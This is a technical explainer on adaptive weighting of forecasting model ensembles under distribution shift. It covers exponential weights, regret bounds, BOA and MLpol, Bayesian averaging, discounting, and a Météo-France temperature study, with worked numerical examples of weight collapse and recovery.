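# Online weighting of model ensembles under distribution shift: when adaptive weights help and when they collapse onto one model

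## The setting: several models, one stream and changing weights

An ensemble combines the outputs of several predictive models into a single prediction. In online weighting, each model's share of that prediction (its weight) changes as the true outcomes come in. For example, an electricity grid operator may forecast demand with a linear regression, a set of decision trees and a neural network. A day later, the operator knows the actual demand and can use each model's error to adjust its weight for the next forecast.

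The practice has two histories, one in forecasting and one in computer science. Forecasters often start with Francis Galton, who noticed in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true figure. Systematic work began in 1969, when Bates and Granger derived the weights that make a combined forecast's error as small as possible on average. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews the half-century that followed. Computer scientists took up the same problem around 1990 and called it prediction with expert advice, which is why much of the literature calls a model an "expert".

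The problem is hard because the best model this month may not be the best next month. Weights that respond to recent results can follow such a change, but they can also concentrate almost entirely on whichever model has done best so far. This is called collapse, and the ensemble then behaves like that one model. Jointly trained gating networks collapse by a different mechanism. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) analyses networks in which the router and the experts learn together, so an expert that receives more weight also receives more training. In the setting here, a model's weight does not affect its training.

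### One round of prediction

Time runs in rounds. A round might be a day, an hour or a single transaction, and each one goes like this:

1. An input arrives: the date, the latest measurements, whatever the models use.
2. Each of the N models produces its own prediction, x_1 to x_N.
3. The ensemble predicts the weighted average, ŷ = w_1·x_1 + … + w_N·x_N. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1.
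4. The outcome y arrives.
5. Each model incurs a loss, a number that grows with its error, such as the squared error (x_i − y)². The ensemble incurs a loss of its own, (ŷ − y)².
6. A rule raises the weights of the models that did well and lowers the others. The new weights apply from the next round.

Step 6 usually uses exponential weights, which multiplies each model's weight by a factor that shrinks as that model's loss grows. With any update rule, the weights in step 3 can depend only on outcomes from earlier rounds.

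Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* for Météo-France, the French weather service, which has run a scheme of this kind for several years. They treat the models as black boxes, so the weighting rule needs each model's predictions but no information about how the model works, and it can combine a physical simulation with a random forest. A model may even retrain itself between rounds, as long as it remains recognisably the same source.

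One consequence is easy to miss. Because every model predicts in every round, the operator can calculate the loss of a model with a weight of 0.001 as easily as that of the leader. So if a model loses its influence, evidence about it keeps coming in, and whether it ever recovers depends on how the rule uses that evidence. (Some systems learn only the loss of the model they actually used, which is a harder problem.)

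The constraint on the weights also keeps the ensemble's prediction within the range of the models' predictions, so if every model is too warm, the ensemble is too warm. Pfitzner and colleagues faced this problem at Chamonix, in the French Alps, where for about ten days one December only two of their eleven forecasts stayed close to the observed temperatures. Those two were deliberately low estimates, the 10% and 30% quantiles of a probabilistic forecast, and on average over the years they predicted the actual temperature poorly. Pfitzner and colleagues kept them in the pool so that the truth would almost always lie within its range. A weighting rule that had already set their weights permanently to zero could not have used them during those ten days.

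*A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) contrasts heterogeneous ensembles, whose members are different kinds of model, with homogeneous ensembles, which contain many learners of one kind. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (Wang, Goude and Yao, 2026) uses a heterogeneous ensemble to forecast French electricity demand. It has seven members: the previous day's value, a ridge regression, two kinds of boosted decision trees, an additive model built from smooth curves, and two neural networks. Combining different kinds of model is meant to bring together models that make different mistakes, but these may still make similar ones because the trained members all learned from the same years of data with the same set of features.

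### Why averaging helps

For squared error there is an exact answer, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. In any single round,

(ŷ − y)² = Σ w_i (x_i − y)² − Σ w_i (x_i − ŷ)².

The left side is the ensemble's squared error. The first sum on the right is the weighted mean of the models' own squared errors, and the second is the weighted spread of their predictions around the ensemble's. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the proof line by line. It starts by splitting each model's error into x_i − y = (x_i − ŷ) + (ŷ − y), then squares both sides and takes the weighted mean. The cross term vanishes because the weighted mean of x_i − ŷ is zero by the definition of ŷ. Rearranging the remaining terms gives the identity.

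If two models predict 11 and 9 when the true value is 10, an equally weighted ensemble predicts 10. The models' mean squared error is 1 and the spread of their predictions is also 1, so the ensemble's squared error is 1 − 1 = 0. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the ensemble predicts 10.8. The models' mean squared error is still 1, but the spread falls to 0.36, so the ensemble's squared error rises to 0.64. With all the weight on the first model, the spread is zero and the ensemble has that model's squared error of 1. Collapse has removed the benefit of combining the two models, although neither model got worse.

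The identity guarantees that the ensemble does at least as well as its average member, but not that it does as well as its best member. The gain is small when the models' predictions are close together, and if both models had predicted 11, averaging them would have changed nothing. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues note that errors ideally fall on opposite sides of the truth, but that this is rare in practice because forecasters tend to build their models with similar methods from overlapping information.

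Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, had five large language models forecast 113 yes-or-no questions about world events, then scored 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among them. The best split used four of the five models. Dropping Grok 4 from it lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant 50% guess scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, although Grok 4 ranked only third on its own. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points each, because their forecasts were so similar that other models in the split could replace them. Aitchison and colleagues regard this ranking as robust and the exact figures as indicative. Even the ranking deserves some caution, because they chose the best split on the same 113 questions they used to score it.

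### The best fixed weights

Suppose two models are unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero over time, and their errors are uncorrelated. Then the best fixed weights are inversely proportional to the models' error variances, so equal weights are best only when the variances are equal. If the better model has error variance 1 and the other has error variance v, the better one should get a weight of v/(1 + v). *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (van Eijk and Ghosh, 2025) states the inverse-variance rule for any number of forecasts.

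| Error variances | Best weights | Best mix | Equal weights | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.2 | 0.545 and 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.0 |

The last three columns give the error variance of each option. When the models are about equally good, equal weights are almost optimal, and collapse onto one model nearly doubles the variance. If someone estimates the weights from data and gets 0.6 and 0.4 instead of the optimal 0.545 and 0.455, the variance is 0.552, slightly worse than with equal weights. When one model is much worse, even total collapse onto the better model beats equal weights. The best mix still gives the weak model a fifth of the weight, because its errors are independent of the better model's.

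This last point changes when the models' errors are correlated. If the error variances are 1 and 4 and the correlation is 0.5, the best non-negative weights put everything on the better model. A weight of 1 on one model is therefore a malfunction only when the other models would improve the ensemble now or soon.

In practice the operator has to estimate the variances and correlations from past errors. This is one reason equal weights are hard to beat, which is a long-standing puzzle in forecasting.

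### How the stream can shift

Everything above assumes that the models' error patterns don't change. Distribution shift, which the machine learning literature often calls concept drift, is a change over time in the data or in how outcomes depend on inputs. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, define a drift by the points in the stream where it starts and ends, and call the distance between them its width.

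A sudden shift has a width of zero. France's first COVID-19 lockdown, in March 2020, came close, with electricity demand changing within days. In a gradual shift, the old and new patterns overlap for a while, and the new one makes up a growing share of the cases. Some researchers add a category for a pattern that changes continuously through intermediate stages. A recurring shift brings back an old pattern. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) gives public transport use on workdays and weekends as an example.

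The weights should respond differently to each kind of shift. After a sudden shift, a long record of past performance is misleading, so the weights should move fast. During a gradual shift, it may be best to split the weight between two models for some time. When shifts recur, a model that looks useless now will be needed again, so discarding it is a mistake. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), the core reason to use ensembles for recurring shifts is that reusing a stored model saves the effort of training a new one.

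The literature also separates a change in the inputs alone from a change in how outcomes depend on them. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) illustrates the first with a weather model trained on autumn data that starts to receive winter data, and the second with a diagnostic model facing new strains of an illness. The distinction matters less for the weights than it might seem, because either kind of change can alter which model is best and the rule in step 6 depends only on losses.

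A shift matters for the weighting only if it changes the models' relative performance. In the French electricity data, the best of the seven fixed models had a typical error (root mean squared error) of about 950 megawatts before the lockdown and 3,200 during it. Wang, Goude and Yao point out that if all the models err in the same direction after a shift, reweighting them cannot remove the shared error.

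### What to compare the ensemble with

Since a weighted ensemble can be no better than its raw material allows, researchers judge it against a comparator. Four come up repeatedly:

- equal weights, which use no information about past performance;
- the best single model, chosen after the fact as the one with the lowest total loss;
- the best fixed mix, the one set of constant weights with the lowest total loss, also chosen after the fact;
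- the best sequence of models, which may switch from one model to another a limited number of times.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced the last of these by dividing the stream into k + 1 segments and allowing a different best model in each. The limit on switches is needed because the comparator could otherwise pick whichever model happened to do best in each round, and no rule could come close to matching it.

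Of the four benchmarks, only equal weights can be used without knowing the future; the other three are for comparison. On the Météo-France data, which covered 33 weather stations from 2020 to 2023, equal weights had a typical error of 1.41°C, the best single model 1.37°C and the best fixed mix 1.23°C. The fixed mix beat the best single model even though the choice of single model could differ by station and forecast horizon.

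The best fixed mix can never do worse than equal weights or the best single model, because both of those are fixed mixes. But either the best fixed mix or the best sequence of single models can be better than the other. If two models err by +1 and −1 in every round, the equal mix has no error, while every sequence has a squared error of 1 per round. If the models take turns being accurate, the best sequence can have much lower error than the best fixed mix.

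Regret is the ensemble's total loss minus the comparator's total loss over the same rounds. It is negative when the ensemble beats the comparator. Theorists usually want the average regret per round to shrink towards zero as the stream gets longer, so that the ensemble eventually does about as well as the comparator without knowing the comparator in advance. Because regret is relative, an ensemble can have zero regret and still be terrible if every model is terrible. Low regret also means little when the comparator is weak, as the following example shows.

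### The running example

Two models, A and B, predict the same stream. For the first 100 rounds, A loses 0.1 per round and B loses 0.3. From round 101 on, A loses 0.3 and B loses 0.1. This is a sudden shift with no noise, so every figure can be checked by hand. The ensemble's loss in each round is the weighted mean of the two models' losses. This leaves out any benefit from errors cancelling, so the example shows only the effect of how the weight is divided and when it moves.

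Over 200 rounds, A loses 10 in the first half and 30 in the second, and B loses 30 and then 10, so each loses 40 in total. Every fixed mix also loses 40, including equal weights at 0.2 per round, because any gain from A in the first half is lost in the second. The best sequence, A for 100 rounds and then B, loses 20.

An ensemble can therefore have zero regret against three of the four comparators and still lose twice as much as the best sequence. An ensemble that loses 25 in total has a regret of −15 against the best single model and +5 against the best sequence. Each round that a rule stays entirely on A after the swap adds 0.2 to its loss. A rule that starts on A and moves everything to B ten rounds late loses 22 in total. If it moves fifty rounds late, it loses 30, and if it takes the full hundred rounds, it loses 40, the same as if it had never adapted.

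## Weights from cumulative loss, and why they run to one model

The exponential weights rule sets the weights from each model's total loss since the stream began. Many papers call it Hedge, the name Freund and Schapire gave it in 1997. All models start with the same weight. After each round, the rule multiplies every weight by e^(−η·loss) and then divides all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again:

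new w_i = w_i · e^(−η·ℓ_i) / Σ_j w_j · e^(−η·ℓ_j)

Here ℓ_i is model i's loss in the latest round. The sensitivity η > 0, which most papers call the learning rate, sets how strongly a difference in loss moves the weights. With η = 0.5, a loss of 0.1 multiplies a weight by 0.951 and a loss of 0.3 multiplies it by 0.861.

These factors compound. After many rounds, a model's weight is proportional to e^(−η·L_i), where L_i is its cumulative loss. The division by the sum affects every model equally, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

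ln(w_A / w_B) = η · (L_B − L_A)

The ratio of two weights therefore depends only on the difference in total loss, and a loss from three years ago counts as much as yesterday's. If B loses c more than A in every round, the difference after t rounds is c·t, and B's weight relative to A's is e^(−η·c·t). This shrinks exponentially however small c is, so a small but persistent difference eventually causes collapse. With η = 0.5, a model that is worse by 0.01 per round falls to a hundredth of the leader's weight in about 920 rounds.

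### The running example under Hedge

In the running example, where the two models swap places after round 100, B's weight moves like this with η = 0.5:

| After round | A's total loss | B's total loss | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 5 | 15 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 0.00005 |
| 150 | 25 | 35 | 0.0067 |
| 190 | 37 | 39 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 40 | 40 | 0.5 |

When the swap happens, B's weight is about one in 22,000. B now loses 0.2 less per round than A, but its cumulative loss is 20 higher, so it needs another 100 rounds to catch up. For most of that time the ensemble is practically identical to A, the worse model.

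The ensemble's total loss is 40.1, against 40 for equal weights and 20 for the best sequence. For any positive η, the total in this example lies between 40 and 40.1. After the swap, the weights retrace their path, so favoring A then adds about as much loss as favoring it saved before. A larger η puts more weight on A, but B's weight still matches A's only after round 200. For B to catch up sooner, the rule has to forget old losses, as smoothing does.

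The recovery time is the accumulated deficit divided by the new advantage per round. If A had led for 1,000 rounds instead of 100, B would have needed 1,000 rounds to catch up, so the ensemble would have taken longer to shift its weight to B.

In theory B's weight never reaches zero, but in a computer it can, because standard number formats round anything below about 10^−324 to zero. Later multiplications then leave it at zero. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025) warn in *Bayesian Ensembling* that a rule of this type can therefore lock onto the wrong model permanently. Storing the cumulative losses and calculating the weights from them avoids the problem.

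### What the regret bound guarantees

Hedge is popular because it comes with a guarantee that needs no assumptions about how the data arise. The proof is short, and de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, set it out in two steps. Suppose there are N models and T rounds, and every loss lies between 0 and 1. Let h be the weighted mean of the models' losses in a round, and define a second quantity, the mix loss:

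m = −(1/η) · ln Σ_i w_i · e^(−η·ℓ_i)

The first step bounds the sum of the mix losses. In each round, the sum inside the logarithm is the factor by which the models' total weight shrinks before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Multiplying these factors over all T rounds gives (1/N) · Σ_i e^(−η·L_i). The sum in this expression is at least e^(−η·L*), the term for the best model, whose total loss is L*. So the mix losses add up to at most L* + (ln N)/η.

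The second step compares h with m. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, shows that h is never more than η/8 above m. Over T rounds the difference is at most ηT/8. Putting the two together:

regret against the best single model ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

For squared error, the ensemble's loss is no larger than the weighted mean of the models' losses, so the bound also applies to the ensemble. The first term comes from starting with equal weights, before it is known which model is best, and it falls as η rises. The second term comes from reacting to noise, and it rises with η. Setting η = √(8·ln N / T) makes the two terms equal and gives a regret of at most √(T·ln N / 2).

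The bound grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. It also grows slowly with the number of models. Going from 11 models to 121 raises it by a factor of only 1.41. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains why no rule can do better in the worst case. If every loss is the result of a fair coin flip, any rule loses T/2 on average, but the best of many models will, by chance, have lost about √(T·ln N / 2) less than that.

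In the running example, the best η is 0.17 and the regret bound is 8.3. The actual regret is about 0.1, well within the bound, even though the weights take 100 rounds to recover from the swap. The bound does not cover recovery time.

Hedge's guarantee also doesn't cover the best fixed mix of models. Suppose one model is always too high by 1 and another is always too low by 1.1. Their squared errors are 1 and 1.21, so Hedge gradually moves all the weight to the first model and ends up with a squared error of 1 per round. A fixed mix with weights of about 0.52 and 0.48 would have no error.

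### From equal weights to follow the leader

As η approaches 0, every multiplier e^(−η·loss) approaches 1 and the weights stay equal. As η grows without limit, the model with the lowest total loss so far gets all the weight, however small its lead, which is known as follow the leader. Hedge with an ordinary η lies between these two extremes.

Follow the leader only partly deserves its bad reputation. According to de Rooij and colleagues, when losses are independent from round to round and one model is better on average, the leader changes only a finite number of times. The regret then stops growing, and follow the leader can beat more cautious rules.

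Follow the leader fails badly when the lead keeps changing. De Rooij and colleagues give an example in which one model's losses are ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other's are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second round on, follow the leader always picks the model that is about to lose 1. Each model loses only about half as much in total.

The best η is hard to choose in practice because its formula requires T, which the operator of a continuous service doesn't have. It also depends on the units of the loss. If someone switches from kilowatts to megawatts, squared errors shrink by a factor of a million, and the old η produces almost equal weights. De Rooij and colleagues therefore developed AdaHedge, which starts with an infinite η and lowers it as the differences between h and m add up. Rescaling the losses does not change its weights.

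### Bayesian model averaging is the same rule

Statisticians reached the same rule through Bayesian model averaging. Each model assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and a model's weight is the probability that it is the true one, given the data so far. After each outcome, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to that outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

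A model's log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With this loss and η = 1, Hedge multiplies the model's weight by e^(ln p) = p, which is the same update as Bayes' rule.

The guarantee is even stronger with log loss and η = 1. The ensemble's loss then equals the mix loss, so the second step of the proof adds nothing to the bound, and the regret is at most ln N for a stream of any length. For 11 models, that is 2.4 in total. But Koolen and de Rooij (2008), in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, point out that the Bayesian average can never do better over the whole stream than the best single model. The probability it assigns to the full sequence of outcomes is an average of the models' probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

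Putting all the weight on one model makes sense if that model is true, and *Dynamic Online Ensembles of Basis Expansions* (2024) treats this collapse as the reason the method is optimal. But when every model is wrong, the weight still collapses onto whichever model is closest to the truth.

Suppose a coin is fair, and one model always gives heads a probability of 0.6 while another always gives 0.3. Their average log losses are 0.714 and 0.780 per toss. After 1,000 tosses, the expected gap in cumulative loss is about 67, which means odds of roughly 10^29 to 1 in favour of the first model. But a mixture with two thirds of the weight on the first model and one third on the second gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5, with an average log loss of 0.693. The Bayesian weights pass near this mixture early on and then leave it for good. More data makes the result worse because the method estimates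 which one of the models is true rather than which mixture predicts best.

### The gradient trick

A small change to the loss makes Hedge compete with the best fixed mix. Instead of using each model's own squared error, the operator uses the linearised loss

2(ŷ − y) · x_i

where ŷ is the ensemble's prediction, y is the outcome and x_i is the model's prediction. If the ensemble was too high, models with lower predictions gain weight, and if it was too low, models with higher predictions gain. The size of the ensemble's error sets the size of the change. So a model gains weight by pulling the ensemble in the right direction, even if its own predictions are poor.

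With the two models that err by +1 and −1.1, equal weights make the ensemble too low by 0.05, so the higher model gains weight. Once its weight passes about 0.52, the ensemble is too high and the higher model loses weight. With a modest η, the weights settle where the ensemble has no error.

The proof that this works in general takes one line of algebra. For any other prediction z,

(ŷ − y)² − (z − y)² ≤ 2(ŷ − y)(ŷ − z)

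because the right side minus the left side is (ŷ − z)². Let z be the prediction of some fixed mix. The right side is then a weighted average of the ensemble's linearised regrets against the individual models. Hedge already keeps each of those small, so the regret against every mix is small as well.

Pfitzner and colleagues note that the trick could make results worse in practice, because Hedge's guarantee against mixes of models is weaker than its guarantee against single models.

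The same idea works for probabilities. Waxman and colleagues study online Bayesian stacking, which looks for the mixture with the lowest log loss. One version is Hedge with the gradient trick applied to log loss. In one experiment, they generated data from 15 weak predictors and gave each of 15 models only one of them, so no model was correct. Over 5,000 observations, Bayesian averaging collapsed onto one model, while stacking kept a mixture close to the best one in hindsight and predicted much better. When they repeated the experiment with the true model in the pool, stacking also moved most of its weight to that model and did nearly as well as Bayesian averaging.

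On real data the gains were smaller. Waxman and colleagues combined 100 models of stock market volatility, and the median score was 3.46 for the gradient version and 3.44 for Bayesian averaging (higher is better). The gradient version beat Bayesian averaging on four of five regression datasets but did worse on the fifth, which came from a robot arm (0.56 against 0.61). The team also had to modify the gradient version to keep it stable on both robotics datasets. More elaborate versions of stacking were more reliable.

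### Rules that adjust to each model: BOA and MLpol

Hedge uses one η for all models. A newer family of rules gives each model its own η, based on its excess loss, which is the model's loss minus the weighted mean loss of all the models in that round. Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, showed that the regret against a model can be kept to roughly √(ln N · V), where V is the sum of its squared excess losses. This second-order bound stays small, even over a long stream, if the model's loss is usually close to the weighted mean.

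Bernstein Online Aggregation, or BOA, comes from Wintenberger (2014), in *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation*. In the version that Pfitzner and colleagues used, each round goes as follows:

1. Calculate every model's excess loss, d_i.
2. Add 2.2·d_i² to the model's running total V_i, and set its sensitivity to η_i = 1/√V_i.
3. Add d_i + η_i·d_i² to the model's score S_i.
4. Make the new weight proportional to η_i · e^(−η_i·S_i).

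The squared term in step 3 penalizes erratic models. If two models have the same average loss, the one whose loss swings further from the ensemble's gets less weight. Step 2 removes the need to choose η by hand.

MLpol, which Gaillard and colleagues call ML-Poly, computes weights without an exponential. In each round, it calculates d_i, the ensemble's weighted mean loss minus model i's loss, and adds it to a running total R_i. The model's weight is proportional to η_i·R_i if R_i is positive and zero otherwise, with η_i = 1/(1 + Σd_i²). A model that has done worse than the ensemble overall therefore gets zero weight, but it can return if R_i becomes positive.

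In the running example, MLpol collapses much faster than Hedge. After one round, B's total is negative and A has all the weight. After the swap, B's total takes 100 rounds to become positive again, and even then B's weight is only about 0.10, because its large past excess losses have lowered its sensitivity. The ensemble's total loss is 40.1, the same as under Hedge.

*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) describes recent variants of Squint, a related rule from 2015, including one that replaces the models' separate sums of squared excess losses with one shared sum. But BOA and MLpol, like Hedge, add up evidence from the first round onwards, and better bounds against a fixed comparator do not make their weights adapt quickly.

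### When collapse does no harm

A weight near 1 is sometimes correct, as in the earlier example with correlated errors and in Waxman and colleagues' experiment with the true model in the pool. Collapse is also harmless when the remaining candidates make nearly identical predictions, since the ensemble's predictions then hardly depend on which one has the weight.

Collapse onto one model increases loss in two situations, which need different remedies. In the first, a mix was better all along, as with the fair coin. Collapse then adds a small loss in every round, and the gradient trick addresses this. In the second, the best model changes later. Collapse adds no loss until the change but may add a great deal afterwards, and the gradient trick does little about it because the linearised losses are also cumulative.

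An operator can't tell from the weights alone which case applies. They can detect the first by tracking what equal weights, or a few other fixed mixes, would have lost over the same rounds. They can't detect the second in advance from past losses, so the only protection is to limit how far a model can fall behind or how small its weight can become.

### The Météo-France temperature study

Pfitzner and colleagues tested these rules on the Météo-France data from 33 stations, which run from 30 March 2020 to 3 September 2023. The eleven models were:

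- the raw output of three weather simulations: AROME, which covers western Europe in fine detail, and the global models ARPEGE and IFS;
- corrected versions of the same three, in which random forests remove systematic errors at each station;
- five quantiles (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) of a corrected probabilistic forecast based on ARPEGE.

The forecasts were for 6 to 84 hours ahead, and each pair of station and horizon had its own ensemble. The table gives the typical error in °C for four rules, with and without the gradient trick. MLprod, also from Gaillard and colleagues, multiplies weights as Hedge does but uses excess losses.

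| Rule | Ordinary loss | Gradient trick |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| BOA | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| MLprod | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| MLpol | 1.38 | 1.24 |

For comparison, equal weights had an error of 1.41°C, the best single model 1.37°C, and the best fixed mix, which can only be identified in hindsight, 1.23°C. Even without the trick, BOA did much better than equal weights and the best single model. With the trick, it came within 0.01°C of the best fixed mix.

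With the gradient trick, BOA was significantly better than the best single model for every combination of station and horizon, and significantly better than equal weights for 99.7% of them. The best fixed mix was still significantly better than BOA for 78%, though the gap was small. BOA also reduced large errors, with 5% of its forecasts off by more than 2.53°C, compared with 2.9°C for equal weights.

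The gradient trick mattered far more than the choice among the four rules, which had practically the same errors when they used it. Without it, MLpol was slightly worse than the best single model, and plain Hedge beat both MLpol and MLprod despite its weaker guarantee. Pfitzner and colleagues conclude that an operator can't use regret bounds to predict which rule will work best and has to test them.

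These results are strong evidence for adaptive weights, but the conditions were favourable. The models' errors ranged widely, from 1.42°C for the corrected IFS to 2.27°C for raw ARPEGE, so equal weights gave too much influence to poor forecasts. There were also more than 1,200 days of data to learn from, and the ranking of the models was fairly stable on average.

The averages do not show the failure at Chamonix, where all four rules kept the weights on the only two accurate forecasts, the 10% and 30% quantiles, near zero during a ten-day cold spell.

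For example, suppose a low quantile forecast has lost 2 squared degrees more per day than the leading model for 600 days, which puts it 1,200 behind. If it then beats the leader by 25 a day during a ten-day cold spell, it recovers only 250, and its weight is still negligible when the cold spell ends. In a follow-up paper, *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II*, Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre (2025) add a second cause, which is that second-order rules favour models close to the ensemble's own prediction. This stabilises the weights but works against an outlier that happens to be right.

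### The National Blend: weights that barely move

The study's main benchmark was the National Blend of Models, which the US National Weather Service uses to combine its forecasts. The blend first estimates each model's recent bias and subtracts it from that model's forecast. It then weights each model in inverse proportion to its recent average loss, with older losses counting less and less.

The resulting weights stay close to equal. Pfitzner and colleagues attribute this to the bias correction, which makes the models more alike, and to the constant rate at which old losses fade. The formula also contributes, because a model with three times the loss of another gets a third of the other's weight, and this ratio stays the same as long as the losses do. In the running example, this would give A and B weights of 0.75 and 0.25 before the swap. Under Hedge, the same difference in loss accumulates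 until B has almost no weight.

The blend's error was 1.31°C, which is better than equal weights and the best single model but worse than all four rules with the gradient trick. BOA was significantly better than the blend for 93% of the combinations of station and horizon. Pfitzner and colleagues changed the blend's loss from absolute to squared error to match how they scored the forecasts. Some of the blend's advantage over equal weights probably comes from its bias correction, which the other rules lack.

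The blend never drops a model, but this did not solve the problem at Chamonix. Correcting the bias of a deliberately low quantile forecast turns it into another forecast of the average, so the pool no longer contains a forecast suited to unusual cold.

### Sliding windows

Pfitzner and colleagues also tried the most direct way to forget old data, calculating every sum over only a fixed recent period, such as the last 60 or 500 days. On average, forgetting did not help. Errors generally fell as the window became longer, with a large improvement at around 360 days, when the window first includes the same season of the previous year. However, errors rose slightly at about 300 and 600 days because the additional data came from the wrong seasons. Beyond about 600 days, extra data helped little.

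Even with a 60-day window, every rule beat both equal weights and the best single model, and BOA had the lowest error at every window length. Météo-France runs BOA with a 60-day window. That isn't the best setting on average, but the window lets the ensemble adjust sooner when the weather service upgrades one of its simulations and the corrected version has not yet adapted to the change.

The weights moved much more with a 500-day window than without one. Part of this was noise, and part was harmless switching between the corrected versions of IFS and AROME, whose forecasts are very similar. Some of it seems to reflect real changes in quality, because all four rules sometimes moved towards the same model at the same time. Even the deliberately biased quantiles occasionally received large weights, but not during the cold spell at Chamonix, because ten days of good forecasts were too few to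 outweigh the other 490 in the window.

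## Smoothing past performance: responsiveness against stability

Under Hedge, model B in the running example needs 100 rounds to erase a deficit that built up over 100 rounds. If losses counted for less as they aged, the deficit would eventually stop growing and B could erase it much sooner. The usual way to discount old losses is to weight the models by a moving average of their losses instead of the total.

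### The moving average and its memory length

An exponential moving average stores one number per model, s_i, and updates it after each round:

new s_i = α · s_i + (1 − α) · ℓ_i

The smoothing factor α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old average kept at each update. A loss that is k rounds old counts α^k times as much as the newest one. After 11 rounds, a loss has 31% of its original influence if α is 0.9, but 2% if α is 0.7. Many papers use α for the share given to the new loss, so an α of 0.1 in those papers corresponds to 0.9 here.

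The memory length is 1/(1 − α), the sum 1 + α + α² + … of these relative influences. It is 10 rounds for α = 0.9 and 100 rounds for α = 0.99.

The main alternative is a sliding window, which Pfitzner and colleagues also tried and which weights the last n losses equally. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010), in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, call a window of 1/(1 − α) rounds roughly comparable to smoothing with factor α. A window drops a loss after n rounds, while an exponential moving average with α = 0.9 still places 35% of its weight on losses more than ten rounds old. However, an unusual loss disturbs a window twice, when it enters and when it leaves, whereas its effect on an exponential moving average fades gradually.

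### Smoothed losses and exponential weights

To turn the averages into weights, the operator can apply a softmax:

w_i = e^(−s_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(−s_j/τ)

The temperature τ sets how sharply the weights favour the model with the lowest average. This looks like a different rule from Hedge, but it is Hedge with old losses discounted. Writing out the moving average from the newest loss backwards gives

s_i = (1 − α) · (newest loss + α · previous loss + α² · the one before + …)

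The sum in brackets is the discounted loss, D_i. Substituting it into the softmax makes each weight proportional to e^(−η·D_i), with η = (1 − α)/τ. If the averages start at the same value for every model, that value cancels. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Context of Errors*, state this equivalence for the weighting part of their forecasting system, ORCA. Their α is the share given to the new loss, so in their notation the sensitivity is α/τ.

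The rule can also update the weights directly, in the form that Chernov and Zhdanov (2010), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss*, use:

new w_i is proportional to w_i^α · e^(−η·ℓ_i)

The update differs from Hedge only in the exponent α on the old weight, and α = 1 gives Hedge. An exponent below 1 pulls the weights towards each other. With α = 0.9, weights of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.984 and 0.016 before the new loss has any effect. If the models then performed equally well, their weights would gradually return to one half each.

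The conversion between η and τ matters when tuning these rules. If one model is worse by c in every round, the log of the weight ratio levels off at η·c/(1 − α), which equals c/τ. Lengthening the memory from 10 rounds to 100 with η fixed makes this log ratio ten times larger, which may be enough to cause collapse, but with τ fixed the log ratio stays the same. Two programs that let the user change α can therefore behave very differently, depending on which parameter they hold fixed.

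### The running example with smoothing

In the running example, the gap is 0.2 per round. Under Hedge, B's deficit grows to 20 by the swap, but with α = 0.9 its discounted deficit cannot exceed 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, however long A stays ahead.

With η = 0.5, the log of the weight ratio levels off at 1, which gives A a weight of 0.73. The table shows B's weight at η = 0.5 and η = 5.

| After round | B's weight, η = 0.5 | B's weight, η = 5 |
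|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |
| 103 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 106 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 107 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 110 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 120 | 0.68 | 0.9995 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |

B takes the lead 7 rounds after the swap in both columns. The leader is the model with the lower discounted loss, which does not depend on η. η only sets how much weight the leader gets.

After k rounds of the new regime, B's old deficit has shrunk to α^k of its size, and B has gained a new advantage proportional to 1 − α^k. If the old and new gaps are equally large, the deficit and the advantage balance at α^k = ½, so the crossover time is k = ln 2 / ln(1/α), or about 0.7 times the memory length. For α = 0.9 that is 6.6 rounds. If the old gap was c_old per round and the new one is c_new, the crossover time is ln(1 + c_old/c_new) / ln(1/α). With α = 0.9, a model that was worse by 0.2 per round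 and is now better by only 0.05 would need about 15 rounds to catch up.

With η = 5, B's weight at the swap is as small as under Hedge with η = 0.5, but B recovers in 7 rounds instead of 100. Recovery time therefore depends on how much past loss the rule still counts against the model, and a tiny weight alone does not make recovery slow.

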